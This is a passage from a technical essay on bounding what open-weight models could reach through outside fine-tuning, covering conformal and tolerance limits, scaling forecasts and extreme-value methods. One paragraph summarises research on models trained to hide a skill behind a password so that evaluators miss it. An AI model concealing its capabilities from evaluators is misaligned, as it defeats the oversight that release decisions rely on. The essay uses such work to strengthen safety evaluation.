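| 5% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 71% | 70% |
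| 85% | 106% | 93% |

The two methods give similar bounds for starting scores in the middle of the range, where the data came from. For scores near the top, the log-odds bound is clearly better. For scores near the bottom, it is much tighter than the other bound, which could be dangerous. If a model scores 5% because it refuses most of the questions, removing the refusals might raise its score to 40%, far above a log-odds bound of 11%. A score of zero, like the one gpt-oss got on some biology questions, has no finite log-odds. A developer should remove refusals before measuring the starting score.

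A quantile in log-odds converts to the same quantile in percent, because the conversion preserves order. If 95% of outcomes lie below a limit in log-odds, the same 95% lie below the converted limit. An average of log-odds generally doesn't convert to the average of the percentages. The average of 50% and 98% is 74%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 87.5%.

### Doing without the bell curve

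Every limit so far assumes a shape for a curve's far upper tail, where 12 models provide almost no evidence. *Conformal prediction* avoids that assumption by using only the ranks of past errors. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set it out in a 2005 book. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) stresses that most of it follows from a few basic facts about *exchangeability*, the assumption that the order of the cases, past and new, carries no information.

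In the simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, the developer divides the past models into two groups and uses one to build a forecasting formula. It then applies the formula to the other group and records how far each model's ceiling was above or below the forecast. It must not measure errors on the models used to build the formula, because the formula already fits those too well.

Say this gives $n$ errors. Now imagine adding the new model's error, which nobody knows yet, and sorting all $n+1$ from smallest to largest. As Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, explain, exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places. For a bound that holds with probability $1-\alpha$, the developer therefore adds to its forecast the past error of rank

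$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 past errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, it adds the 95th smallest.

The 12 rises can serve as errors from a very crude forecast that fine-tuning adds nothing. At 95% confidence, the rule uses the error of rank $\lceil 13 \times 0.95 \rceil = 13$, but there are only 12 errors, so no finite bound exists at that level. At best, the developer can use the largest rise, 21 points, as a 92% bound, because the next model will exceed it with probability 1/13. A finite 95% bound requires at least 19 past errors.

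The bell-curve formula gave a 95% limit of 21.2 from the same 12 models. It could do so only by assuming the shape of a tail that nobody had observed. That assumption might be reasonable, but with only 12 models, much of the claim depends on it.

A better forecast lowers the bound by making the errors smaller, but the bound holds at the stated rate even if the forecast is worse. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) makes this point about conformal methods in general, where the choice of error measure affects how wide the prediction is but not whether the guarantee is valid. Fong and Holmes note that splitting the data tends to widen the intervals and makes them depend on how the cases were divided.

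None of this helps if exchangeability is false. If the 12 rises had grown with each release, from 1 point for the oldest model to 21 for the newest, we would expect the next one to exceed 21, and the 1-in-13 figure would be far too low. Because models from one family share errors, a dozen of them may also amount to only a few separate cases. Higgins and colleagues treat exchangeability as a judgement that the cases may differ but that nobody can say beforehand which will be higher. A developer that gave its new model extra hacking data during pretraining has a reason to expect a larger rise. It should include this in the forecast, then ask whether the remaining errors are exchangeable.

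### Coverage holds on average

A 95% conformal bound holds with a probability of at least 95%, but Dunn and colleagues point out that this probability covers the past data and the new case together. If many developers each collected their own past models, calculated a bound and released one new model, at least 95% of those bounds would hold. The bound that one developer calculates from its particular set of past models may be much more or less reliable than that.

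The same is true of the bell-curve prediction limit. Proschan (1952), in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, showed that a 95% limit for one future observation is identical to a limit that covers 95% of the population on average over repeated samples. He warned readers not to assume that 95% of all later observations would fall within the limits from any one sample.

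A margin's coverage depends on which past errors the developer happened to observe. If a developer uses the largest of 19 past errors as its margin, the margin covers less than 90% of future models only if all 19 errors fell in the lowest 90% of the distribution. The chance of that is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. The chance that the margin covers less than 95% is $0.95^{19}$, or about 38%. Similarly, the bell-curve limit from 12 models covers less than 90% of future models roughly one time in eight and less than 95% about a third of the time.

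*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of medical reviews. When a review had five studies that differed a lot from one another, the one method that reliably reached 95% coverage on average hardly ever produced an individual interval with coverage near 95%. About 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of true effects, and a few covered only 20% to 60%, so the average hid dangerously narrow intervals behind ones that were far too wide. The problem largely disappeared with 100 studies, but there aren't 100 independent open-weight releases to learn from.

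Tolerance limits address this, because they control how often the data produce a poor bound. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how to get one without assuming any particular curve. His equation, as *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* puts it, gives the sample size needed for the extremes of a sample to enclose a desired share of any continuous population with a specified probability. For an upper limit only the largest value matters. It falls short of covering a share $P$ only if all $n$ past errors lie in the lowest $P$ of the distribution, so the confidence is

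$$1 - P^n.$$

If the developer uses the largest past error as its bound, it needs 59 past errors to be 95% confident that the bound covers 95% of models. With 12, it can be only 46% confident. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent draws from one distribution. The same assumption would matter if a developer treated its own fine-tuning recipes as repeated trials.

Even with 59 errors, the 95% is still an average in another sense, because it covers different kinds of models. Suppose that out of 100 future models, 80 are ordinary assistants and 20 have unusual training data. A bound might hold for 79 of the 80 assistants and 16 of the 20 unusual models. That meets the 95% rate overall, but the bound fails for one in five of the unusual models. A developer knows before release which kind of model it has. If the model is unusual, the developer should not quote the 95%, because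 it has good reason to think the bound is more likely to fail for its model.

Fong and Holmes describe a version of the method that ranks errors separately within each group, such as the pupils in one school. It gives each group its own guarantee, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the earlier ones in its group. But the errors must then come from the same group, so for a 95% guarantee a developer would need at least 19 past errors from unusual models of the same kind. For a new design, it may have none.

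## How well can the ceiling be predicted before release?

The forecast in the 12-model example assumed no gain from fine-tuning. A better forecast would let the developer use a smaller margin. Before release, a developer knows how much compute it spent on pretraining, how the model's scores changed during pretraining, and how its own fine-tuning runs are going. Researchers have tried forecasting from all of these.

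### A curve for fine-tuned scores

In the study closest to this question, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that 98% of models stay below. Their main source was the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same six tests on thousands of open-weight models until it closed in March 2025. Many entries were fine-tunes of a few popular base models. The team used about 5,000 existing results and ran the tests on another 2,400 open-weight models, mostly released between April 2024 and March 2026.

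They plotted each model's score against the compute that went into pretraining its base model, and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta z)}}.$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, so adding 1 to $z$ means ten times the compute. The curve starts at $y_0$ and can rise by at most $L$. The parameters $a$ and $\beta$ set where the rise happens and how steep it is. Because $\beta$ cannot be negative, more compute never lowers the curve. With invented values of $y_0 = 0.10$, $L = 0.60$, $a = -46$ and $\beta = 2$, the curve passes through 40% at $10^{23}$ operations, 63% at $10^{24}$ and 69% at $10^{25}$, and never goes above 70%.

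Zhang and colleagues chose the four values by minimising a slightly smoothed pinball loss at the 98% level. They also tried a more flexible rising curve, which did no better overall on later models.

The researchers argue against fitting a curve through the highest score at each level of compute, because that score depends on how many people happened to try and can be set by one strange model. On the leaderboard, a fine-tune of the tiny Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a set of reasoning puzzles, while the next best fine-tune of the same base model scored 36%. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but they note that isolated jumps like this can come from training on the test questions.

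The table gives the fitted curve's value at $10^{24}$ operations. It also compares how much post-training (fine-tuning by the developer or anyone else) typically added to a base model's score with how well the curve fit later models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98% curve at $10^{24}$ operations | Gain from post-training | Later models above the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Small | About as many as intended |
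| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Small | About as many as intended |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Small | About as many as intended |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 53.5% | Small | About as many as intended |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Large | Somewhat too many |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Large | Too many |

The last two columns show that the curve did worst on the two benchmarks where post-training had added most, which is awkward for a release claim. It held up on the other four, where post-training had added little and so there was less to improve. Six benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but a developer worried about a skill that fine-tuning improves a lot should expect its forecast to perform more like the one for mathematics.

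### How the curve did on later models

To test the curve, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: everything up to June 2024, then each of the next three quarters, through March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next one. Within each band of compute, they compared the share of later models on or below the curve with the intended 98%. The average gap, which they call calibration error, was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

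An average coverage error of 2.2 points is large for a curve that was supposed to leave only 2% of models above it. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so an error on the cautious side is never more than 2 points. In some bands, therefore, more than 4% of models beat the curve, over twice the intended rate. Even on the four stable benchmarks, where the team reports coverage within 2 points of the target, the share of models above the curve could be anywhere from zero to double what a developer had planned for.

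A line drawn at 100% would have a lower calibration error, exactly 2.0 points, but would be useless as a forecast. The team therefore also reports the pinball loss, which penalises a curve for being needlessly high. By that measure, the S-shaped curve was about 21% better than the flat line on later models. If the models' average score were 40%, the line at 100% would have about two and a half times the curve's loss.

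The predictions failed most in mathematics, especially when the team used the earliest period to predict the next. Across the benchmarks, the largest errors were concentrated in a few bands of medium to high compute. A good average over all bands is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in the bands that developers of large models care about.

Each of these tests covered only the next quarter, but a release claim might have to hold for a year. The 2,400 extra models allow a longer test, because some of them came out after the leaderboard closed. Zhang and colleagues split these later models into fine-tunes of base models that were already on the leaderboard and models from new families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old curves stayed above the best new scores on every benchmark except mathematics, where there were several notable outliers. The mathematics curve had risen mainly at the high-compute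 end, with little sign of improvement among smaller models.

This is encouraging, since the curves held for up to a year and across a change of model family on five of six tests. But the comparison is visual, with no coverage rate for the new families. The new base models with the most entries were also small: 90 models were built on Qwen3 4B, 42 on Gemma 3 1B and 39 on SmolLM3 3B. It would take many more large models to show that the curves hold for a new family near the frontier.

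Results from an older version of the leaderboard, which used different tests, are less reassuring. On several of those tests, including grade-school mathematics and truthfulness, the curve jumped between the first two periods. By the third period every test was saturated, and on all but one, extra compute brought little or no gain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that models had trained on their questions. Whatever the reason for the jump, a developer that had fitted a curve to the early results would have set its bound far too low.

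If a new kind of recipe raises the ceiling, the team expects a run of results above the current curve in the next period, and would then fit a new one. That works well for planning a training budget, but the new curve comes too late for a developer that has already published the weights.

### From 3% to 94% in mathematics

The largest change in the study comes from a separate calculation, which uses the number of parameters in place of compute. For a model with $x$ as the logarithm of its parameter count and release date $t$, Zhang and colleagues model the log-odds of the 98% score as

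$$\alpha + \beta x + \phi(t) + \delta g(t) + \theta x\,g(t).$$

The term $\phi(t)$ is a smooth trend over time. The switch $g(t)$ is 0 before a cutoff date and 1 after it, so $\delta$ allows for a jump at that date and $\theta$ allows the effect of size to change afterward.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th-percentile score in mathematics rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. In log-odds, which allow for the compression of scores near 0% and 100%, the rises are about 6.2 and 1.8, so mathematics still rose more than three times as much. If a developer had measured the best 13-billion-parameter models at the earliest date and added 20 points, its bound would have been 71 points below the latest score in mathematics and 17 points below the latest on MMLU-Pro.

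These rises overstate what fine-tuning did to any particular set of weights, because the later 13-billion-parameter models were different models, often trained on far more text. Pretraining compute grows roughly with parameters times data, so training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.5 times as much compute as training one of the same size on 2 trillion. The calculation treats the effect of this extra compute as an effect of time.

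Some of the rise in mathematics could also come from models having seen the test questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in a related case by comparing models' scores on the AIME 2025, a school competition, with their scores on an older mathematics test. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their scores on the older test would predict, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15, with 90 models). The researchers could not rule out modest contamination.

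For a release claim, a more useful quantity is the best score among a base model's fine-tunes minus the base model's own score, which the team plots but gives little attention in the paper. These differences are real versions of the 12 invented rises, measured on fixed weights, and they were largest for instruction following and mathematics. A developer could calculate them for dozens of base models from the leaderboard's results and the team's published scores.

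### What the curve leaves out

The curve predicts the same score for every model with the same pretraining compute. Its forecast for a coding test would therefore be the same for a model trained on unusually large amounts of code as for one trained on almost none. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute often scored lower than those with less, so the developer's other choices clearly matter. They describe compute as a practical way to organise the data and say that other factors also affect performance.

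The curve also has no input for the attacker's budget. The formula counts only the base model's pretraining, so it gives the same prediction for a weekend of fine-tuning on one graphics card as for millions of dollars of reinforcement learning. The fitted height reflects what people on the leaderboard spent, and most of them probably spent far less than the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

Then there is the difference between most models and the best one. The team avoided the maximum because it rises with the number of people who try, but for a developer, the number of people who try is part of the problem. If each fine-tune of a base model has an independent 2% chance of beating the curve, the chance that at least one of $n$ does so is

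$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

If each fine-tune independently has a 2% chance of exceeding a 98% curve, the chance that at least one does is about 50% with 34 fine-tunes and 87% with 100. In the first quarter of 2025, the leaderboard listed 197 fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B, though fine-tunes often copy one another, so the number of independent attempts was smaller. Still, for a popular model, a 98% curve for individual fine-tunes is closer to a point forecast of the ceiling than to a bound that all the model's fine-tunes have a 98% chance of staying under.

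The coverage figures also depend mostly on popular base models. Among base models with at least ten entries in the first period, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B account for 299 of 436 fine-tunes. A curve could reach 98% coverage by working well for those two and still fail for a less popular base model.

Developers often release models that used more compute than earlier open ones, but Zhang and colleagues did not test their curve on such models. To avoid extrapolating, they checked later models only where their compute overlapped with that of the models used to fit the curve. The formula gives a number for any amount of compute, but nobody has measured how often that number is too low for models above this range. Data on frontier models, many of them closed, are a reason for caution, because scores on graduate-level science questions rose with pretraining compute but scores on two mathematics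 tests showed no such pattern.

None of the six benchmarks measures hacking or the skills needed to make a biological weapon, so a developer would have to run its own dangerous-capability test on many older models before it could fit a curve. That may be affordable, because the team devised a way to choose which models to test. It favours those that would most reduce the curve's uncertainty per unit of cost and spreads them across the range of compute. This recovered nearly the same curves for about 20% of the cost of testing every model, and for as little as 5% on two benchmarks.

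### Forecasting from smaller or half-trained models

A developer can forecast its own model's scores from how they improve during pretraining, or across smaller models of the same design. The method goes back to 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as compute grows. Loss does not directly measure skill at a task, so later researchers added a step that converts predicted loss into a test score. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) successfully predicted the average score over many tasks this way, but gave only point forecasts and left predicting individual tasks to future work.

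Individual tasks turned out to be much harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined how scores on the earlier paper's 46 tasks changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before improving suddenly. The sudden improvements are the most worrying for a safety claim, because tests on small models don't reveal them in advance.

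Even a smooth trend may not carry over to a slightly different test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Three showed clearly different trends between the groups, although the groups had trained on some of the same data. On a test of common sense, one group's scores rose and fell, while the scores of the other group, which used a different number of answer choices, followed a clean curve. So before relying on a trend, a developer would have to check that it appears in its own tests, with its own settings.

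The 39% figure is the share of tasks whose scores closely follow a particular simple curve. Some of the other 61% might be predictable in another way, so the figure doesn't measure how often forecasts fail. The tasks also come from a single earlier study. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might overcome the difficulties, and some of these researchers have since looked for such methods.

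Predictions from small models can fail because the models were poorly tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of larger ones, up to 268 million. The result depended heavily on how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, were tried at each size. No trend was visible with 4 combinations, a rough one appeared with 64, and the prediction was accurate only with 256. If a developer tries four fine-tuning recipes on small models and extrapolates the best scores, its prediction may mostly reflect an unlucky choice of settings.

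Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, the same effort should get a developer closer to the ceiling on a large model than on a small one. But this experiment covered only pretraining, and the researchers warn that small errors still compound when they extrapolate to larger models.

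Forecasts with stated uncertainty are more recent. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the histories of 144 pretraining runs, each scored on 66 tasks. The network takes a model's scores over the first 20% of a run, together with how well the model predicts individual pieces of text, and forecasts the later scores. On runs outside its training data, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula. In that comparison, the formula had the advantage of using the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have.

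The network also predicts quantiles, and 77.6% of the true scores fell between its 10th and 90th percentiles. That is good calibration, since the target was 80%, but the paper does not report how often scores exceeded the 90th percentile. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks, with an average error of 0.5 points on a test of common sense and 5.3 on a reading test.

The old formula's errors were about four times as large on models with a different design and different training data as on new runs of familiar models. The network's advantage was largest on those unfamiliar models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method, which gives 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores. Nearly all of the intervals contained the actual score. The test excluded related models of the same size but could include other sizes from the same family,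 so it was easier than forecasting for a new family.

These methods predict a model's score at the end of pretraining, which the developer can measure before release. Their forecasts matter here as a rough guide to how accurate forecasting can be. If researchers with a model's whole early training history still miss by several points on some tests, a forecast of what outsiders will achieve by fine-tuning it over the next year should carry a wider margin.

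### Forecasting a fine-tuning run

When a developer fine-tunes its own model as an attacker would, it can also try to predict how those runs will end. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how accurate such predictions are on 682 real training runs from public records. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the training code. It predicts eight later points on the run's curve, giving a median and an 80% interval for each.

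They compared 11 language models with eight other methods, such as fitting a curve to the visible part of the run. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last visible value and 1 for a perfect one. A score of 0.65 means the typical error was 35% as large as from repeating the last value.

| Type of run | Best curve fitter | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.66 | 0.70 |
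| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Runs by the wider community | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, and its loss usually falls smoothly. Reinforcement learning produces a noisy reward, and most forecasting methods barely beat assuming the last value will repeat. Yet OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning to look for worst-case abilities in gpt-oss. The community runs, which come from 184 authors on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, are probably closer to what happens after a release. Forecasting skill drops on these runs mostly because their records are sparse and noisy.

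Zhao and colleagues also found that the reinforcement learning results fell within the 80% intervals 85% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 69% of the time for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini tended to predict that rewards would keep rising when they had levelled off. This made it a poor forecaster overall, but its errors were mostly overestimates, which are safer for someone who wants an upper bound. In one group of 30 runs where the reward did keep climbing, it was the only model whose forecasts of the final value were not clearly too low. Those are the runs that would exceed a release bound, so a developer choosing a forecaster by average skill could easily pick one that underestimates them.

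Even a specially trained forecaster needed extra work to be well calibrated. When the team trained a small language model to write its quantiles as text, its 80% intervals contained 89% to 93% of outcomes. A separate component for the quantiles brought coverage to 79% but made the median forecasts 4% to 17% less accurate. On another set of 350 runs, the best curve fitter's 80% intervals contained only 53% of outcomes. Language models are usually overconfident on general forecasting questions too. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 of them on 90% intervals, and the best model's intervals contained the answer 79% of the time. Developers should therefore check any forecaster's intervals against finished runs before relying on them.

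A forecast from the first fifth of a training run helps only after someone has started the run. Zhao and colleagues also gave the models a run's settings and description without any of its curve. On 100 pretraining and supervised fine-tuning runs, the errors of the two strongest models were three to four times as large as when they saw the first 20% of the curve. A developer forecasting what outsiders will do after release has even less information, because it doesn't know their settings either.

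Adding records of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726 to GPT-5.6 Sol's input reduced its errors on loss curves by 39%. A larger database helped because it was more likely to contain a close match. Developers have many private records of this kind, so they may be able to forecast their own runs better than these results suggest.

Developers could use such forecasts to stop weak runs early and spend the compute on trying more recipes, which would raise their measured lower bound on the ceiling. In a replay of past pretraining experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run per group to continue. On average, its choice ended very close to the best and used 34% to 43% less compute than keeping the early leaders would have needed. For supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however, its choices were no better than keeping the early leaders. A run heading for failure also may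 not show it in time. With a limit of one false alarm for every five healthy runs, every method that relied on general signs of trouble caught fewer than half of the failures in advance.

A loss or a reward is not a score on a dangerous-capability test. The study comes closest to measuring the attainable ceiling in a smaller experiment on AI agents that do research. The curve in this experiment shows the best score an agent has found so far as it tries successive ideas, much as a developer's best result rises while it searches for better recipes. Such a curve stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. Given the first 5% to 20% of a single agent's work, no forecaster did better than assuming the agent would never beat its best score so far, and the language models often predicted gains that did not come.

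The forecasts became useful when several agents worked on the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol used the first 20% of all the runs on each task to rank about 100 tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual one, and it did better with eight runs per task than with two. A developer could copy this by having several teams or agents search separately for dangerous fine-tunes, then comparing their progress. The forecasts of the final score were weaker, with a skill of 0.33, no better than a simple statistical baseline. They were also forecasts of the median run's final score, while a release claim has to bound the best run's score.

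## Can a bound cover fine-tuning recipes nobody has tried?

A developer's own fine-tuning runs are a small sample of what other people could do with the weights. If the developer could draw that sample at random from a known list of recipes, it could infer something about the whole list from a few dozen runs.

### The best of 59 runs

Suppose the list contains every recipe that an outsider might use. The developer draws 59 of them at random, runs them all and takes the highest score as its bound. By Wilks's formula, with recipes in place of past models, its confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of the list is

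$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.951.$$

With 58 runs the confidence would be 94.9%, just short of the usual target.

Nuclear engineers use the same formula in reactor safety analysis. They simulate an accident 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the worst result as the limit. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and fit with existing regulation. The limit is usually higher than the true 95th percentile. For a standard normal distribution, *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) puts the 59-run limit at 2.31, compared with a true 95th percentile of 1.645.

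The engineers can draw inputs at random because they listed the range and likelihood of each one beforehand. Nobody has such a list for fine-tuning recipes. Even with one, the developer would only have a bound on what a randomly picked recipe can add, and a release claim has to bound what the best recipe on the list can add.

### The best of everybody's runs

If a limit holds for 98% of fine-tunes, at least one of 100 independent fine-tunes will probably exceed it. For a 95% chance that all 100 stay under the limit, it has to be high enough that only about one fine-tune in 1,950 would exceed it.

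Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, found the same problem with reactors. They took the highest of 58 random draws from a skewed distribution, then repeated this 1,000 times. In line with Wilks's formula, 949 of the 1,000 new maximums were above the true 95th percentile. But 224 were also above the first maximum, even though the first happened to be high. On average, a second team that makes as many draws as the first will get a higher maximum half the time.

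More generally, say the developer makes $m$ runs and everyone else makes $N$, all drawn from the same list. The highest of the $m+N$ scores is equally likely to come from any of the runs, so the chance that it belongs to an outsider is

$$\frac{N}{N+m}.$$

If the developer does 59 runs, outsiders do 100, and every run is equally likely to be the best, the chance that an outsider gets the best result is 63%. To lower that chance to 5%, the developer would need 19 times as many runs as the outsiders, or 1,900. At $1 million a run, they would cost $1.9 billion.

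Pál and Makai regard this as a weakness of the reactor rule, which is debatable, because someone worried about a single accident can reasonably limit a single draw. Their objection applies much better to open weights, where many people draw and only the highest score matters. Their remedy is to fix the safety limit in advance and count how many runs stay below it. By their approximate formula, 99 runs out of 100 below the limit is enough for 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes are acceptable. This doesn't work for open weights, because if one fine-tune in 100 passes the level of concern, the highest attainable score is above that level, and an attacker will want the recipe that passed it.

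Evaluators who are outnumbered by outside fine-tuners could make up for it with greater skill. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends comparing the two groups' labour and skills when judging whether evaluators' results limit what others could get out of a model, at least in a "stationary" deployment. A downloaded model fits that condition poorly, because the labour and skill outside the company keep growing after release.

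Copying reduces the number of independent attempts, which helps the developer. But people copy the recipes that worked best and try to improve them, so attempts can get better over time, unlike random draws.

Suppose 1% of the recipes on the list use a trick that adds 15 points. There is a 55% chance that none of the developer's 59 random runs uses it. The resulting bound may still be correct for 95% of the list, but an attacker who has read about the trick will use it every time.

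### How much does the recipe matter?

If every competent recipe led to about the same score, none of this would matter much. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time comparing recipes for reinforcement learning. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had held back. To each recipe's results they fitted the curve

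$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the score after training with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting score. The score levels off at $A$, the recipe's plateau. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises.

Recipes levelled off at different plateaus, and one of the largest differences came from numerical precision. Reinforcement learning software often uses separate programs to generate answers and to train on them, and small rounding differences between the two disturb the training. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the plateau from 52% to 61%, a gain more than four times the 2-point margin the team allows for differences between repeated runs. A release claim would be unlikely to list numerical precision as a separate recipe class, yet a developer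 that missed this fix would have set its lower bound on the ceiling nine points too low.

The team combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which levelled off at 61%. Recipes modelled on published ones from DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax did worse. Raising the model's answer limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted ScaleRL's plateau to 64.5%, and so did a larger batch size. Both changes slowed progress at first, so a developer that screens recipes with short trials could discard the ones that would have ended highest. It could also mistake a technical failure, such as the instability in the DeepSeek-style run after 6,000 hours, for the model's limit.

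Each good choice seemed to matter much less once the others were in place. The team undid them one at a time, training for 16,000 hours each time, and every version plateaued within about 2 points of the others, even the one without the precision fix. So a team with an excellent recipe may conclude that the details hardly affect the plateau, even though an ordinary recipe leaves a team nine points short with no way of knowing it.

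Forecasting worked well for a single stable recipe. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a 100,000-hour run predicted a plateau of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. The forecast depended on using an S-shaped curve. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, predicted 100% from the same points, and 74% when the team left out more of the early ones. An accurate forecast for one recipe doesn't show where a different recipe would level off. The evidence also comes mostly from mathematics, with test problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the differences between recipes could be larger or smaller for hacking or biology.

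The answer probably depends largely on whether the skill is already in the weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. With 10 to 100 parameters, they recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. With thousands to tens of thousands, they recovered 95%. Because so few parameters can hold very little new knowledge, the training must mostly have given access to skills that the model already had.

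*Bits That Count* (2026) draws the same distinction by measuring how much usable information a model takes in during training. A single example was sometimes enough to unlock an existing skill, while teaching a new skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Almost anyone can unlock a skill the model already has, so limiting a claim to attackers with small budgets achieves little. But the developer can unlock it too. If training a few thousand parameters recovers most of the gain, many recipes will probably reach about the same score, and the developer's best run may be close to the ceiling. When fine-tuning has to teach the skill, the data and the method matter more, and one team's best run is weaker evidence. A developer could find out which case applies by repeating this kind of experiment on its own model. However, the 95% is a share of the gain from the researchers'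 own full fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out a larger gain from a better recipe.

Even when a model already has a skill, whether evaluators find it can depend on the method they use. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, showing the model a few solved examples worked fairly well, and steering its internal activations did not work. Evaluators who knew only about activation steering would have reported that the skill was absent. Hofstätter and colleagues add that people have sometimes brought out a model's hidden capabilities long after its release.

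### Extrapolating beyond the best run

If outsiders will try more recipes than the developer can, the developer might extrapolate from its highest scores. *Extreme-value theory* is the branch of statistics that estimates events rarer than any on record, such as the losses from a burst dyke. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution takes one of only a few shapes. For a score $S$ above a high threshold $u$,

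$$P(S > u + x \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The width $\beta$ describes how spread out the high scores are, and $\xi$ describes the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is negative, scores cannot exceed $u + \beta/|\xi|$. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-x/\beta}$, so each extra point makes a score rarer by the same factor. If $\xi$ is positive, very high scores remain plausible.

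Say one recipe in ten scores above 45 on a hacking test, and $\beta$ is 3 points.

| Shape $\xi$ | Score that 1 recipe in 100 exceeds | Score that 1 recipe in 10,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 50.5 | 56 |
| 0 | 52 | 66 |
| 0.2 | 54 | 90 |

A developer that has made 100 runs will have about ten scores above 45. An estimate of $\xi$ from ten values has a standard error of about 0.3, so the developer couldn't tell which of these rows applies. The rows' figures are nearly the same for 100 recipes, where the developer has data, but differ by 34 points for 10,000. Working in log-odds would keep the answer below 100%, but the estimate would still rest on about ten values.

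The method has worked for a related problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to know how dangerous the most effective of many harmful requests would be. For each request they measured $p$, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, and converted it to

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

They assumed that on this scale the tail has $\xi = 0$, so the logarithm of the share of requests above $\psi$ falls in a straight line. They fitted that line to the ten highest values and extended it. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the values were too low 72% of the time.

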